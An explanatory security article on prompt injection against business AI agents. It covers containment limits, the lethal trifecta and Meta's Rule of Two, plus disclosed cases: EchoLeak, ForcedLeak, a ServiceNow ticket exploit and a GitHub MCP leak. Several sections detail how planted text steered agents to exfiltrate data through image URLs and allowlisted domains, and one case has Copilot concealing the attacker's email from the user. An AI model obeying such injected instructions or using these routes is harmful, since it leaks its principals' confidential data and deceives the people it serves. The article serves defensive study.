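# Restricting customer-facing and internal AI agents: what containment does and does not protect against

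## Internal and customer-facing AI systems, and how text becomes a command

A large language model is a program that takes in text and writes a likely continuation, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Companies build these models into software that answers customers, sorts support tickets, searches contracts and prepares payments. Many companies forbid AI systems to talk to customers but let employees use them for internal work behind the corporate firewall, because they reason that strangers cannot manipulate a system they cannot reach. Whether that reasoning holds depends on what the internal system reads and how the model handles text written by strangers.

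### Workflows, agents and who can start them

The industry has no settled definition of "agent". Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, wrote in its December 2024 guide *Building effective agents* that some of its customers use the word only for fully autonomous systems, while others use it for software that follows a prescribed sequence. Anthropic distinguishes workflows from agents by what determines the next step. In an **AI workflow**, software fixes the steps in advance and a language model does some of them. For example, a program takes each incoming invoice, has the model extract the amount and the due date, and writes both into a spreadsheet. In an **AI agent**, the model chooses its own next steps and uses tools such as search, email or a database to carry them out.

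In an AI agent, the developer's software sends the model a prompt containing standing instructions, the employee's request and a list of available tools. If the model replies with a tool call, which is text naming a tool and the values to pass to it, the software runs the tool, adds the result to the prompt and sends everything back to the model. This repeats until the model writes a final answer or the software reaches a preset limit. The model only writes text, and other software acts on that text in the mail server or database, with whatever permissions the organisation gave the agent.

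A **customer-facing system** is one that people outside the organisation can talk to directly. An **internal system** is one that only employees or other company software can start, wherever the text it reads comes from. An agent that summarises customers' support tickets for staff is therefore internal, even though customers wrote nearly all of its prompt.

### Four restrictions under one name

"Containment" can refer to any of four restrictions, and a company may have one without the others.

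| Restriction | What it limits | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on customer-facing use | Who can converse with the system | The website has no chatbot; only staff can open the assistant |
| Network firewall | Which connections may enter or leave the company's network | A computer on the internet cannot connect to the assistant's server |
| Access control | Which records the system may read and which actions it may take | The assistant can open supplier contracts but no personnel files |
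| Isolation of running code | What a program can reach from the machine it runs on | Code that the assistant writes runs in a sandbox, a closed environment with no route to other files |

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) covers isolation and the management of identities and permissions under separate headings. The Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre wrote this guidance with five agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The agencies advise organisations never to give an agent broad or unrestricted access, and to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. This advice limits what an agent can access, whereas a ban on customer-facing use limits who can talk to it.

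### Direct and indirect prompt injection

Prompt injection is an attack in which someone gets a model to follow instructions that its developer or user did not give. It can be direct or indirect, and the difference matters a good deal for internal systems.

In **direct prompt injection**, the person talking to the model types the instructions. *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks*, from Schneier on Security, gives the example of a drive-through customer who orders a double cheeseburger and large fries, then tells the worker to ignore previous instructions and hand over the contents of the cash drawer. A human worker would refuse, but a chatbot might comply.

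In **indirect prompt injection**, an attacker puts instructions in content that the model reads while working for someone else. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 analysis from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), describes a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs against a job's requirements. One candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview. The candidate has no account on the recruiter's system and never interacts with the model directly.

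Emails and web pages can also carry such instructions. ASD's ACSC and its partners warn of phishing emails that get an email-monitoring agent to download malware, and of search results that bring an attacker's text into the prompt. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) extends the problem to instructions in images, video and audio. **Untrusted content** here means any text, image or file that someone without authority over the agent could have written or altered.

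Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, ranks the sources of an agent's instructions from most to least authority as the developer, the operator who deploys the agent, the user, and the environment, which covers everything the agent reads through its tools. Direct injection comes from the user, and indirect injection comes from the environment. In practice, most agents treat what their tools return as highly trustworthy even though the environment has the least authority. Chu calls this "principal trust inversion".

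### What databases have and language models lack

Security engineers have seen a similar problem with SQL, the language programs use to query most databases. Suppose a web page lets people search for a supplier by name, and the program behind it builds the query by pasting whatever they type between two quotation marks. Typing a name normally returns a record. But if someone types a quotation mark followed by more SQL, the mark closes the quotation early and the database runs the rest as part of the command, which may expose or delete the whole table.

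Parameterised queries prevent this. The program first sends the database the query with a placeholder for the name, and the database determines the structure of the command from that alone. The program then sends the name, which the database treats only as a value to look up, even if it contains quotation marks or SQL commands.

Engineers dealt with other old flaws of this kind in similar ways. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) cites buffer overflows, where an attacker's data spills into memory that controls the program, and cross-site scripting, where a visitor's input becomes part of a web page's code. Engineers contained the first with measures such as non-executable memory, and the second by encoding input before a page displays it. The paper concludes that structural defenses succeeded where detection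 failed.

Prompts have no structure that can be fixed in this way. A parser can use SQL's grammar to tell a command from a value, but English has no grammatical mark that separates an order from a report of an order. "Please pay the attached by Friday" is an instruction when a manager types it and data when it appears in an email the model is summarising. As David C puts it, inside a language model there is "only ever 'next token'".

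Developers use special tags to mark which parts of a prompt come from the user and which come from a tool, and train models to obey the first and use the second only as information. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested whether models preserve this distinction internally. They wrapped identical passages of text in different tags and trained a simple classifier to identify the tag from the model's internal activity. They then wrapped the user's side of real conversations in the tag for tool output. In the four models they examined, the classifier still put the probability of "user" at 76 to 88%, and that of "tool" never above 20%. The models internally represented text that sounded like a user's request as one, even when it was labelled as tool output. The four models had only 20 to 120 billion parameters, so the exact figures may not carry over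 to the largest systems.

A proof from June 2026 reaches the problem from the other end. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, start from the first thing a model does with text, which is to convert each token into a list of numbers. It uses one conversion table for the whole prompt, so the word "pay" in an employee's request and the word "pay" in an invoice go in as the same numbers. Later layers mix the numbers from all parts of the prompt, and the next tool call comes out of the mixture. Now imagine an observer who sees only these internal numbers and has to guess whether they stem from trusted or untrusted text, with even odds beforehand. The best possible guesser errs with probability

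P = ½ × (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, is 1 if the two kinds of text never look alike inside the model and 0 if they always do. At a TV of 0.9, the best guesser is still wrong one time in twenty. Training cannot close the gap with certainty either, because it covers finitely many examples and an attacker can encode the same content in infinitely many ways. Pant and colleagues conclude that no mechanism working solely inside such a model can guarantee that its decisions about tools depend only on what untrusted text means, and never on how someone has encoded it.

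This result concerns guarantees and gives no rate at which attacks succeed, so a model could fall short of the guarantee and still resist nearly every attack people try. For the deeper layers, the proof also assumes, rather than derives, that trusted and untrusted text overlap. Measurements by Ye and colleagues make that assumption look reasonable, at least for the models they examined. The theorem does not cover designs in which separate software decides whether a tool call may go ahead. A few months earlier, Schneier on Security had said it was unknown whether anyone can build an immune model that takes commands and untrusted input through one channel. The proof answers that question for perfect guarantees, but how close to immune a model can get is still an empirical question.

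Developers have plenty of partial remedies, such as marking external content more prominently, training models to give instructions priority over anything in the data, and running a detector over incoming text. David C grants that some of these make attacks harder, and is scathing only about filters for known bad phrases, since an attacker can reword an instruction endlessly. *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?*, a 2024 paper, had already proposed a formal definition and a measure of that separation, and tested whether prompt engineering and fine-tuning improved it. According to Narisetty and colleagues' summary of the paper, neither did so reliably.

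The NCSC therefore concludes that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated in the way SQL injection can be. Its worry is based partly on the history of SQL injection attacks, which peaked around 2010, after databases had become a core part of many websites whose owners had done little about the risk. Sony Pictures, LinkedIn and the Indian government were among those who lost data, according to The Record's *UK intelligence warns AI 'prompt injection' attacks might never go away*. David C expects a similar wave if companies embed language models in most of their applications without designing for prompt injection.

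### The confused deputy

If the model cannot reliably identify whose instructions it is following, the damage depends on what it has permission to do. In computer security, a **confused deputy** is a program that someone tricks into using privileges they don't have themselves, and the original case did not involve AI.

In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Norm Hardy told a "nearly true" story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can execute, and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler kept usage statistics in its own directory, so Tymshare's staff had given it permission to write there. The billing records were in the same directory. One customer learned the billing file's name and gave it to the compiler as the file for debugging output. The operating system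 checked that the compiler had permission to write there and let it overwrite the billing records.

Hardy showed that the obvious repairs all fail. The compiler could refuse to write to any file in that directory, but some customers might legitimately need to write there. It could refuse the billing file by name, but there were other sensitive files, and someone would have to update the compiler whenever a new one appeared. The compiler "serves two masters". It held authority from both the company and the customer, and had no way to specify which it was using. Hardy's remedy was the capability, a token that both identifies a file and grants the right to write to it. A customer gives the compiler a token for the output file, and cannot make it write to the billing file without a token for that file.

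David C calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy" because he sees no way to fix it, unlike the classical confused deputy. The comparison with Hardy's compiler suggests why. The customer's file name entered the compiler at one known point, where a programmer could attach the customer's authority to it. There is no such point for an invoice in a prompt, because it can influence every token the model writes afterwards, including the choice of tool and the values passed to it.

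The NCSC's advice assumes that the confusion will occur. It asks designers to work out what would happen if an attacker had direct access to the agent's tools, and to limit that with **deterministic controls**, rules that ordinary software enforces regardless of the model's judgement. David C also passes on a rule of thumb from an online discussion: when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. An agent reading mail from strangers would then have no more power than the strangers do. The rule is simple, but its author conceded, as The Record noted, that it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents". David C suggests that a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use for a language model.

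### An invented example: the accounts assistant

The joint guidance from ASD's ACSC and its partners describes a hypothetical confused deputy, an AI agent in a purchasing department with broad access to financial systems, email and contracts. The attacker gets in by compromising a tool the agent uses. The following case is also hypothetical, but it does not require a compromised tool.

A manufacturer of industrial pumps forbids AI systems from talking to customers. Its website has no chatbot, and employees answer every customer enquiry. For internal work, the company runs an accounts assistant behind its firewall, and only the accounts department can start it. The assistant is an AI agent. An employee gives it a task such as "process this morning's invoices", and the model decides which steps to take.

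It has tools to read the mailbox where suppliers send emails and invoices, look up contracts and supplier records, draft payments that an employee then releases, and message colleagues and suppliers. It therefore has access to confidential records, reads text written by outsiders, and can send information out.

An employee asks the assistant to process the morning's invoices from the mailbox. The assistant opens one for a delivery of seals. The invoice names a real supplier, the amount is plausible and the layout is the usual one. Below the payment terms, a paragraph in small, pale type is addressed to the assistant. It contains instructions to use a new account number, because the supplier's bank details have supposedly changed, and to send a copy of the current supply contract to an email address "for verification".

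## What a ban on customer-facing agents removes, and what it leaves

The pump manufacturer's ban didn't keep that paragraph out, because the invoice came by ordinary email and an employee started the assistant. But the ban does stop other things, and a company should know what they are before dropping it.

### The case for the ban

A public chatbot lets a stranger try again after every refusal and use each reply to adjust the next attempt. Simon Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, describes a study that shows how much this helps attackers. A team that included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind tested 12 published defenses against attackers that adapted as they went. One attacker was a language model that conversed with the defended system over 32 sessions of five rounds each. The attacks got past all 12 defenses, although the developers of most of them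 had reported that almost no attacks succeeded.

Someone who sends a malicious invoice has a harder job. Zhang, Bertran and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Instruction Override*, built test cases around such attackers, including vendors, partners and clients of a company whose internal assistant reads what they write. The attacker has to write the text in advance and can put it only in places that someone in that role normally controls. The attacker cannot watch the agent reason or alter anyone else's records, and does not know exactly what task the employee will set. These limits fit the invoice sender, who gets one attempt per invoice and may never see a reply.

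The attacker still gets some feedback, though. A fraudster notices when money arrives, and can send another invoice if it doesn't. If the company bought its assistant from a large vendor, the fraudster may be able to buy the same product and rehearse on it. Still, each failed attempt takes time and leaves an email in the company's mailbox, whereas a failed message to a chatbot takes almost no effort and carries little risk.

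The ban also keeps a chatbot from making promises to customers. In November 2022, after a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page that ruled out applications after travel. Air Canada refused to give Moffatt the reduction, and Moffatt brought a small claim before a tribunal in British Columbia. The airline argued that it could not be liable for what its agents, servants or representatives said, including a chatbot.

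In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued in effect that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. Christopher Rivers of the Civil Resolution Tribunal called this "a remarkable submission". He found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and he saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a website against another. He ordered the airline to pay 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees, for a total of 812.02.

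The sum is tiny and, as Business Law Today notes, the ruling is not a court decision. But the chatbot gave the wrong answer to an honest question, without anyone attacking it, and a large company's chatbot may answer thousands of those a day. A company without a chatbot avoids this risk, although an employee can still paste an internal assistant's mistake into an email to a customer. Rivers thought it made no difference whether the wrong information came from a static page or a chatbot, so the company probably couldn't blame the software in that case either. With the ban, though, the employee may catch the mistake before the customer sees it.

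The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, gives the ban some support in its June 2026 brief, *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*. It describes externally facing agents as "more exposed to untrusted inputs", and warns that agents deployed within an organisation can pose insider threats. The Forum offers no measurements for the comparison, and internal agents can still be exposed. Its example of prompt injection is an email that an unknown sender writes to steer a user's email agent.

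### Who may talk and who may write

A ban on customer-facing use does not change who writes the emails, invoices and web pages that an agent reads. A company that buys seals and sells pumps has to read what outsiders send it.

The firewall doesn't block the malicious invoice. The manufacturer wants to receive invoices, so the firewall's rules let email through, and this one arrives over the same permitted connection as the legitimate ones. Many companies also scan attachments for malware, but "our bank details have changed" contains no code for a scanner to find and is dangerous only because of what it means.

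Internal systems therefore differ a good deal in their exposure. A rough way to grade one is by the least trustworthy source it reads.

| What the system reads | Example at the pump manufacturer | Who could plant instructions | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed reference documents | Approved safety manuals | The few employees who can change them, or someone using their accounts | Lowest |
| Text any employee can edit | Internal wiki, shared folders, chat | Any employee or contractor, or someone with a stolen account | Moderate |
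| Text from customers and suppliers | Emails, invoices, support tickets | Anyone who can write to the company, including someone who has broken into a supplier's mailbox | High |
| The open web | Search results | Anyone who can publish a page that the agent finds | Highest |

The grades depend on text staying where it started, but people often move it. An employee who copies a customer's email into the wiki has moved an outsider's words into a source that looks internal. A manual that the company downloaded from a supplier is still the supplier's text, even in a folder that nobody can edit.

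The ban stops strangers from talking to the agent, retrying and reading its replies, but insiders can still do all three, and so can a thief who logs in with an employee's password. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies describe an agent that has broad write access so that it can install software updates on company devices. A malicious insider asks it to apply a security patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The insider doesn't belong to the privileged IT group, but the agent's permissions cover both tasks, so it does both. This is direct prompt injection by someone whom the ban explicitly allows to use the system.

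### The lethal trifecta

Knowing who can plant text does not tell a company how much damage the text could do. For theft of data, Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, looks for three capabilities in the same agent:

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content
- the ability to communicate externally.

Willison calls the combination of untrusted content, private data and an external channel the "lethal trifecta". The content carries the attacker's instructions, the data is what the attacker wants, and the channel delivers it. If a designer removes any one of these, the theft fails even when the model follows the instructions. Willison prefers this to buying a product that claims to catch 95% of attacks, because he considers 95% a failing grade in web security.

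Some external channels are easier to overlook than an email tool. Willison notes that anything that makes a web request can carry data out, including loading an image. Injected text might tell the model to put an image in its answer and write the stolen data into the image's web address. When the employee's device tries to load the image, it sends that address to the attacker's server, which records it. A link works the same way if the employee clicks on it. Data can also leave through approved addresses. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Willison, 2025) explains that the EchoLeak flaw could let data leave Microsoft 365 Copilot through a Microsoft domain that the company's own rules allowed.

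By June 2025, Willison had listed more than a dozen products in which researchers had found this kind of vulnerability. The vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the route by which data could leave. But no vendor can do that for a customer that connects mail, database and web tools from three different suppliers.

A ban on customer-facing use removes none of the three capabilities and may even steer attention to the wrong system. A public chatbot with access only to the pump catalogue has nothing confidential to steal, while the accounts assistant has all three capabilities.

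### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on the trifecta and covers more kinds of damage. Until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, Meta says, an agent working without supervision should have at most two of these properties in one session:

- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data
- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally.

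Changing state means altering something outside the conversation, such as a file, a customer record or a payment. A new session begins when the agent starts again with a fresh prompt. If a task needs all three properties in one session, Meta wants either human approval of the agent's actions or another reliable check.

Meta gives the example of an email assistant that receives a spam message with instructions to forward the user's inbox. The developer could let the assistant read mail only from trusted senders, or keep it away from real data, for instance by running it in a test environment. The developer could also let it write only to trusted recipients, or have a person check each draft. The Frontier Model Forum suggests similar limits and warns that they make agents less useful. For example, an accounts assistant that reads only known suppliers' mail will miss the first invoice from a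 new supplier.

An agent can also switch between pairs of properties partway through a session. In Meta's example, an agent first uses the internet without access to anything private, then loses its ability to communicate when it opens internal systems. The switch has to be one-way because any malicious text from the web is still in the prompt, and turning communication back on could let that text make the agent send private data out.

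The two frameworks give different results if the pump manufacturer blocks every outgoing message and web request from its accounts assistant. That breaks the trifecta, because the assistant can no longer send the contracts out. Under Meta's rule the assistant still has all three properties, because it drafts payments, which Meta's rule also counts. Willison welcomed this addition, writing that the one problem with his trifecta was that it covered only data theft, when an agent with tools can do nastier things.

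Meta's diagram labelled every pair of properties "safe", including A and C. Willison objected that an agent that reads untrusted text and can change things may do harm without seeing any private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that B includes access to any sensitive system, so an agent without B can change only things that don't matter, such as files in a sandbox. Meta also replaced "safe" with "lower risk".

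Ayzenberg's reply saves the rule but makes it stricter than it first looks. If the payment system is sensitive, an agent that can draft payments has both B and C. So do most agents that do useful work in a business, since few companies would pay for one that changes only unimportant things. In practice, the rule therefore forbids such agents from reading strangers' text without supervision.

mbgsec's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), a security blog's commentary on Meta's post, asks how anyone is supposed to separate untrusted spam from private email when both sit in the same inbox. The manufacturer's accounts mailbox has this problem, because one tool for reading it brings in A and B together. mbgsec also doubts Meta's plan for an internal coding agent, which would filter everything the agent reads according to who wrote it. Most changes to code carry no cryptographic signature, so the filter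 would often have to take the stated author on trust.

Verifying who wrote an input may not be enough to make it trustworthy. Chromium's *Rule of 2*, the browser-security policy that inspired Meta's, counts an input as untrustworthy if it comes from an untrustworthy source or has a non-trivial grammar. Taken literally, that definition would cover every English sentence, including a colleague's memo. Chromium's policy is concerned with programming errors that corrupt memory, however, so applying its definition directly to language models would be a stretch.

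mbgsec also asks whether an agent's own stored notes count as "state". This matters because Meta applies its rule to one session at a time, and the Forum warns that malicious text can enter an agent's memory and reappear later. Suppose the accounts assistant reads invoices on Monday with its payment and messaging tools switched off, and saves a note that a supplier has a new bank account. On Tuesday, with its mailbox access switched off and the payment tool back on, it uses the note to draft a payment. If notes don't count as state, and the assistant's own notes count as trusted, neither session breaks the rule.

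Meta doesn't present the rule as sufficient. It says that users may approve a warning blindly, that companies still need least privilege, and that the rule does not address less serious results of prompt injection, such as misinformation in an agent's answer.

### What the invoice could do without leaving the building

The ban on customer-facing AI doesn't affect how outsiders' text reaches the accounts assistant or where the assistant's output goes. In the assistant's prompt, only the employee's request and the company's standing instructions come from people with authority over it. The other text includes emails, which anyone who knows the mailbox address can send, and contracts with clauses that suppliers drafted. It also includes supplier records, which probably contain details that suppliers entered on a form. The assistant's output includes messages to suppliers outside the company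 and payment drafts that an employee releases. Its messages to colleagues and its final answers go to people who are likely to act on them.

One of the two instructions in the seal invoice's paragraph was to send a copy of the supply contract to an outside address. This is a textbook case of the trifecta, and the manufacturer could stop it by letting the assistant write only to addresses in its supplier records. That restriction would fail against an attacker who had taken over the supplier's real mailbox.

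The other was a new account number, which needs no outgoing message. The assistant puts the fraudster's number into a payment draft, which sits inside the firewall until an employee releases it. The bank then sends the money as the company instructed. *A2AS* (2025), a paper that proposes a security framework for AI agents, describes the same fraud against a financial assistant that extracts details from invoices so that other software can schedule the payments. It warns that there is no guarantee that employees will verify those details at scale. The fraud doesn't require an agent, since an AI workflow that copies account numbers from invoices into payment software could make the same mistake while following its fixed steps correctly.

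The planted text also doesn't have to look like an instruction. Zhang and colleagues define indirect prompt injection by authority, so content is an attack if it is meant to influence a decision that its source has no right to determine. In one of their cases, an agent settles a dispute between a buyer and a seller. The authorised refund in the platform's order record is $899.99, but the buyer wants $1,074.99. In the evidence, the buyer could tell the agent to pay the higher sum, cite a false policy that adds a $175 repair cost, claim that the system cannot process a smaller refund, or state that the authorised total is $1,074.99. All four lead to the same payment, but only the first is a command. In the seal invoice, "our old account is closed" could have the same effect as "use this account".

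Under this definition, a document can be authoritative on some questions and not on others. An invoice is authoritative on what the supplier wants to charge. If the supplier inflates the amount, that is an ordinary lie, which someone can check against the order. But if the manufacturer's policy is to pay only the account in its supplier record, the invoice has no authority over which account is paid. Zhang and colleagues suggest that agents accept each consequential value only from a source with the authority to set it, a rule that labels on data can enforce. The payment tool would then take the account number from the supplier record, even if the invoice listed a different one.

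Few of the study's attacks on the company's internal assistant aim to steal anything. In three of the 28 cases, the attacker tries to gain access to information. In six, the attacker tries to get into a meeting or get a rival out of one, and in five, to make their own business look more urgent or a rival's less so. Across the study's three settings, attacks changed the outcome in 17% of runs without a defense, averaged over five models that are no longer the newest.

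Harm of this kind can also be hard to notice afterwards. In the agencies' scenario of the over-privileged purchasing agent, the attacker modifies contracts and approves payments without triggering an alert. The audit logs show a trusted agent using permissions it has, and the investigation starts late. A company that monitors only for data leaving its network would not detect the attack.

Software can compare an account number with a record, but in 17 of the 28 cases the damage is in text that the assistant writes, such as the body of an email, where there is often no single correct value to compare. Suppose an employee at the pump manufacturer asks the assistant to rank three quotations for seals. One supplier has added a line saying that independent tests found its competitors' seals to fail at high temperatures, and the assistant puts that supplier first. The assistant hasn't sent out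 any data or changed any records. An assistant that could only read documents and answer questions would pass both Willison's test and Meta's, and it could still produce this ranking. Meta counts misinformation in an answer among the lower-consequence outcomes, which seems too low a rating if the company is about to sign a three-year contract. To catch the error, the employee would have to read the three quotations and look for evidence of the tests, which is most of the work the assistant was supposed to save.

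## Disclosed flaws: internal assistants steered by outside content

The pump manufacturer's assistant is a made-up example, but security researchers have steered real products of the same kind with text sent from outside. A researcher who finds such a flaw usually reports it privately to the vendor, allows time for a fix, and then publishes. Many flaws also get a CVE number, which identifies them in a public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, and a CVSS score, which rates their severity from 0 to 10.

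### EchoLeak: one email to Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions from their company's material. Before the model writes an answer, software searches the employee's mailbox, files, internal websites and chats for relevant passages and adds them to the prompt, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. Reddy and Gujral (2025) note in *EchoLeak*, a case study of the flaw, that only people inside the organisation can open Copilot and that at the time it could not send an email on its own. It therefore had no obvious way to communicate externally.

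Anyone can email an employee, though. In January 2025, Aim Labs, then Aim Security's research department, found that one email from any address could make Copilot leak confidential data.

The email first had to get past a classifier that Microsoft used to catch injected instructions. Aim Labs phrased the instructions as a request to the employee and never mentioned AI or Copilot. Many office emails ask someone to look something up and pass it on, so the classifier had little basis for flagging this one.

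The email then had no effect until an employee asked a question that led Copilot to retrieve it into the prompt. Retrieval software typically turns each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, does the same with the question, and picks the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's. An email about one subject would match few questions, so Aim Labs wrote a long email that the software would split into passages, and repeated the instructions under headings on subjects such as staff onboarding and leave of absence. The researchers didn't know exactly how Copilot's retrieval worked, but in their tests this was enough to make Copilot retrieve the email when asked about various topics.

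If an employee asked how to apply for leave, the prompt would contain the question, some company documents, earlier messages from the chat and the attacker's email. In the email, the attacker instructed the model to pick out the most sensitive information in the prompt, so they didn't need to know what secrets the company had.

Getting the data out took the most work. The instructions had the model write a link to the attacker's site, with the stolen data in the web address. Copilot removed outside links from its answers, but its filter recognised only the most common way of writing a link, and Aim Labs found others that worked. An employee would still have had to click the link, so Aim Labs had Copilot use the address for an image, which loads without a click.

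The browser had its own safeguard, a content security policy that listed the domains that could supply images. The attacker's server was not on the list, but many Microsoft services were, and Aim Labs searched them for one that would fetch an outside address. A SharePoint service did so only if the employee had accepted an invitation to the attacker's site, but a Microsoft Teams service did so for anyone. The browser requested the image from Teams, which then requested it from the attacker's server, using an address that contained the data.

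The email also included a request that its "recipient" not mention it, supposedly for compliance reasons, so Copilot left it out of its answer. At most, the employee would have seen a broken image. No one had to open the email or follow a link, which makes EchoLeak a **zero-click attack**. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes a similar, earlier Copilot flaw from February 2024, in which an emailed injection made Copilot search the inbox and hide what it found in a link, but the employee had to click the link. Microsoft fixed that flaw in July 2024.

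EchoLeak could expose only what was in the prompt when the employee asked a question. But over weeks of ordinary use, that could add up to a good deal of what the employee was allowed to read.

Microsoft deployed a full fix on its own servers in May 2025 and published an advisory on 11 June, the day Aim Labs disclosed the attack. Customers had nothing to install, and Microsoft said none had been victims. As far as Aim Labs knew, no administrator setting would have prevented the attack before the fix. Banning customer-facing chatbots would not have reduced a company's exposure to it.

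Reddy and Gujral argue that the attack would have failed if Copilot never used mail from unknown outside senders to answer questions about internal matters. They suggest that Copilot include such mail only when an employee explicitly asks for it. This would inconvenience a purchasing department, which routinely asks about outsiders' emails, but it would protect an employee who only wants to know about leave. They based the proposal on reasoning about the published attack and ran no experiments.

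*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes a related attack, ShadowLeak, in which a crafted email steered ChatGPT's Deep Research agent while it had access to a Gmail account. The agent visited the attacker's address from the provider's servers, so the request that carried the data out never passed through the user's browser or the company's network. Monitoring there, including the company's firewall, could miss the theft entirely.

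### ForcedLeak: a web form that fed the sales agent

Companies use Salesforce's software to keep records of customers and sales. Its Agentforce platform adds AI agents that employees can ask to look up those records and draft replies. Salesforce's Web-to-Lead feature collects enquiries from potential customers, or leads, through a public web form and stores them in the same database.

Someone who fills in the form never talks to the agent, but an employee may later ask the agent to deal with the enquiry, and the agent then reads what that person typed. Noma Labs (2025), the research team of a company that sells security for AI agents, used this route in *ForcedLeak*. Noma put its instructions in the description of the enquiry, which could hold 42,000 characters, while the fields for name, company and email address allowed only 40 to 80.

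In the demonstration, an employee asked the agent to check the lead, answer the lead's questions and draft an email with the results. The questions included a request for the email addresses of the company's other leads. The agent looked them up and put them into the web address of an image, as Copilot had done in EchoLeak.

Salesforce also had a list of approved domains for images. One had expired, and Noma bought it for five dollars. The domain was still on the list, so the browser trusted it and sent the addresses to a server that Noma controlled.

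The employee's request helped the attacker because it told the agent to answer whatever the lead had asked. Noma calls this wording its final, optimised prompt, so a company whose staff gave narrower tasks may have been harder to attack. Still, answering a potential customer's questions is an ordinary task for a sales department.

Noma reported the flaw on 28 July 2025. According to Hackread's *ForcedLeak Flaw in Salesforce Agentforce AI Agent Exposed CRM Data*, Salesforce had fixes in place by 8 September, before the disclosure on 25 September. It regained control of the domain and limited its agents to a list of trusted addresses. PromptArmor's *One key way Salesforce mitigates AI risk* explains that the software now replaces any address not on the list with a placeholder before the browser displays the agent's answer. Noma described no attacks on real customers, and Salesforce mentioned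 none in its statement to Infosecurity Magazine.

This is the clearest example of customers influencing an agent they cannot talk to directly. Despite its ban, the pump manufacturer could have the same problem through a box on its website labelled "How can we help?"

The fix also didn't stop outsiders from giving the agent instructions. PromptArmor notes that removing addresses from answers doesn't secure the agent's tools, which need other defenses. In April 2026, Security Boulevard reported that researchers had again put instructions into a public Salesforce lead form, and this time the agent emailed them the lead data. They had found a similar flaw in agents built with Microsoft's Copilot Studio, which followed instructions entered in a SharePoint form and also sent data out by email. Both companies patched the flaws. Salesforce also made human confirmation the default for agents' email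 actions, according to Claw Times, a news site that cites VentureBeat.

### ServiceNow: a ticket that borrowed an administrator's rights

The text that steers an agent may also come from an employee. Companies use ServiceNow to handle support tickets, and its Now Assist agents can summarise tickets and update records. In November 2025, AppOmni, a company that secures business software, published tests by Aaron Costello, then its chief of security research. Costello created a user account that could open tickets but could not read other users' tickets. From that account, he opened a ticket whose description instructed any agent reading it to copy in the text of another, confidential ticket.

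An administrator then had an agent work on the ticket. The agent's job was only to read and categorise tickets, but Now Assist lets agents find others on their team and pass tasks to them. The first agent passed a task to a second agent that could read and change records, and that agent copied the confidential text into the low-privileged user's ticket, where the user could read it.

ServiceNow's access rules worked as designed. By default, the agents run with the rights of the person who started them, and the administrator was allowed to read both tickets. David C passed on a rule of thumb that a model's privileges should drop to those of whoever wrote the text it is reading. Following that rule would have stopped the copy.

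This case also shows that blocking outside communication may not be enough. The stolen text never had to leave the company's systems, because the thief had an account there. In other tests, Costello got agents to give a user the administrator role and, where email was available, to send records out.

ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout. ServiceNow told Costello that the agents' behaviour was intended, and it updated its documentation instead of issuing a patch. Costello largely agreed and told The Hacker News (2025) that the discovery was alarming because it "isn't a bug in the AI". The default settings put agents deployed in the same place on one team and make them visible to one another, often without the administrators' knowledge.

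AppOmni recommends separate teams of agents for separate tasks, so that an agent reading tickets cannot call on one that changes records. It also recommends running powerful tools in a supervised mode, in which a person reviews each action first. According to Costello, the attack works only when tools run without such review. Customers have to find and change these settings themselves, whereas Microsoft could fix EchoLeak for everyone at once.

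### GitHub: from a public bug report to private files

GitHub stores software projects in repositories, which can be public or private. Anyone with an account can normally file an issue, such as a bug report, on a public repository. GitHub offers a connector that lets AI agents read issues and change files with a user's permissions. The connector uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect models to tools.

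*GitHub MCP Exploited* (Invariant Labs, May 2025) showed that an agent with access to a user's public and private repositories can leak private data. The researchers set up a public repository for a simple game and several private ones, then planted instructions in an issue on the public one. When the owner asked an agent running Claude 4 Opus to look at the open issues, the agent followed the planted instructions, read the private repositories and wrote what it found into a pull request, a proposed change to the game that anyone could view. The pull request included the names of private projects and the owner's salary and plan to move to South America.

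The data leaked on GitHub itself, through the connector and permissions that the owner wanted the agent to have, so the agent didn't need to contact an attacker's server. Willison had warned about customers assembling the lethal trifecta from several suppliers' tools, but in *GitHub MCP Exploited* he pointed out that this single connector supplied all three capabilities.

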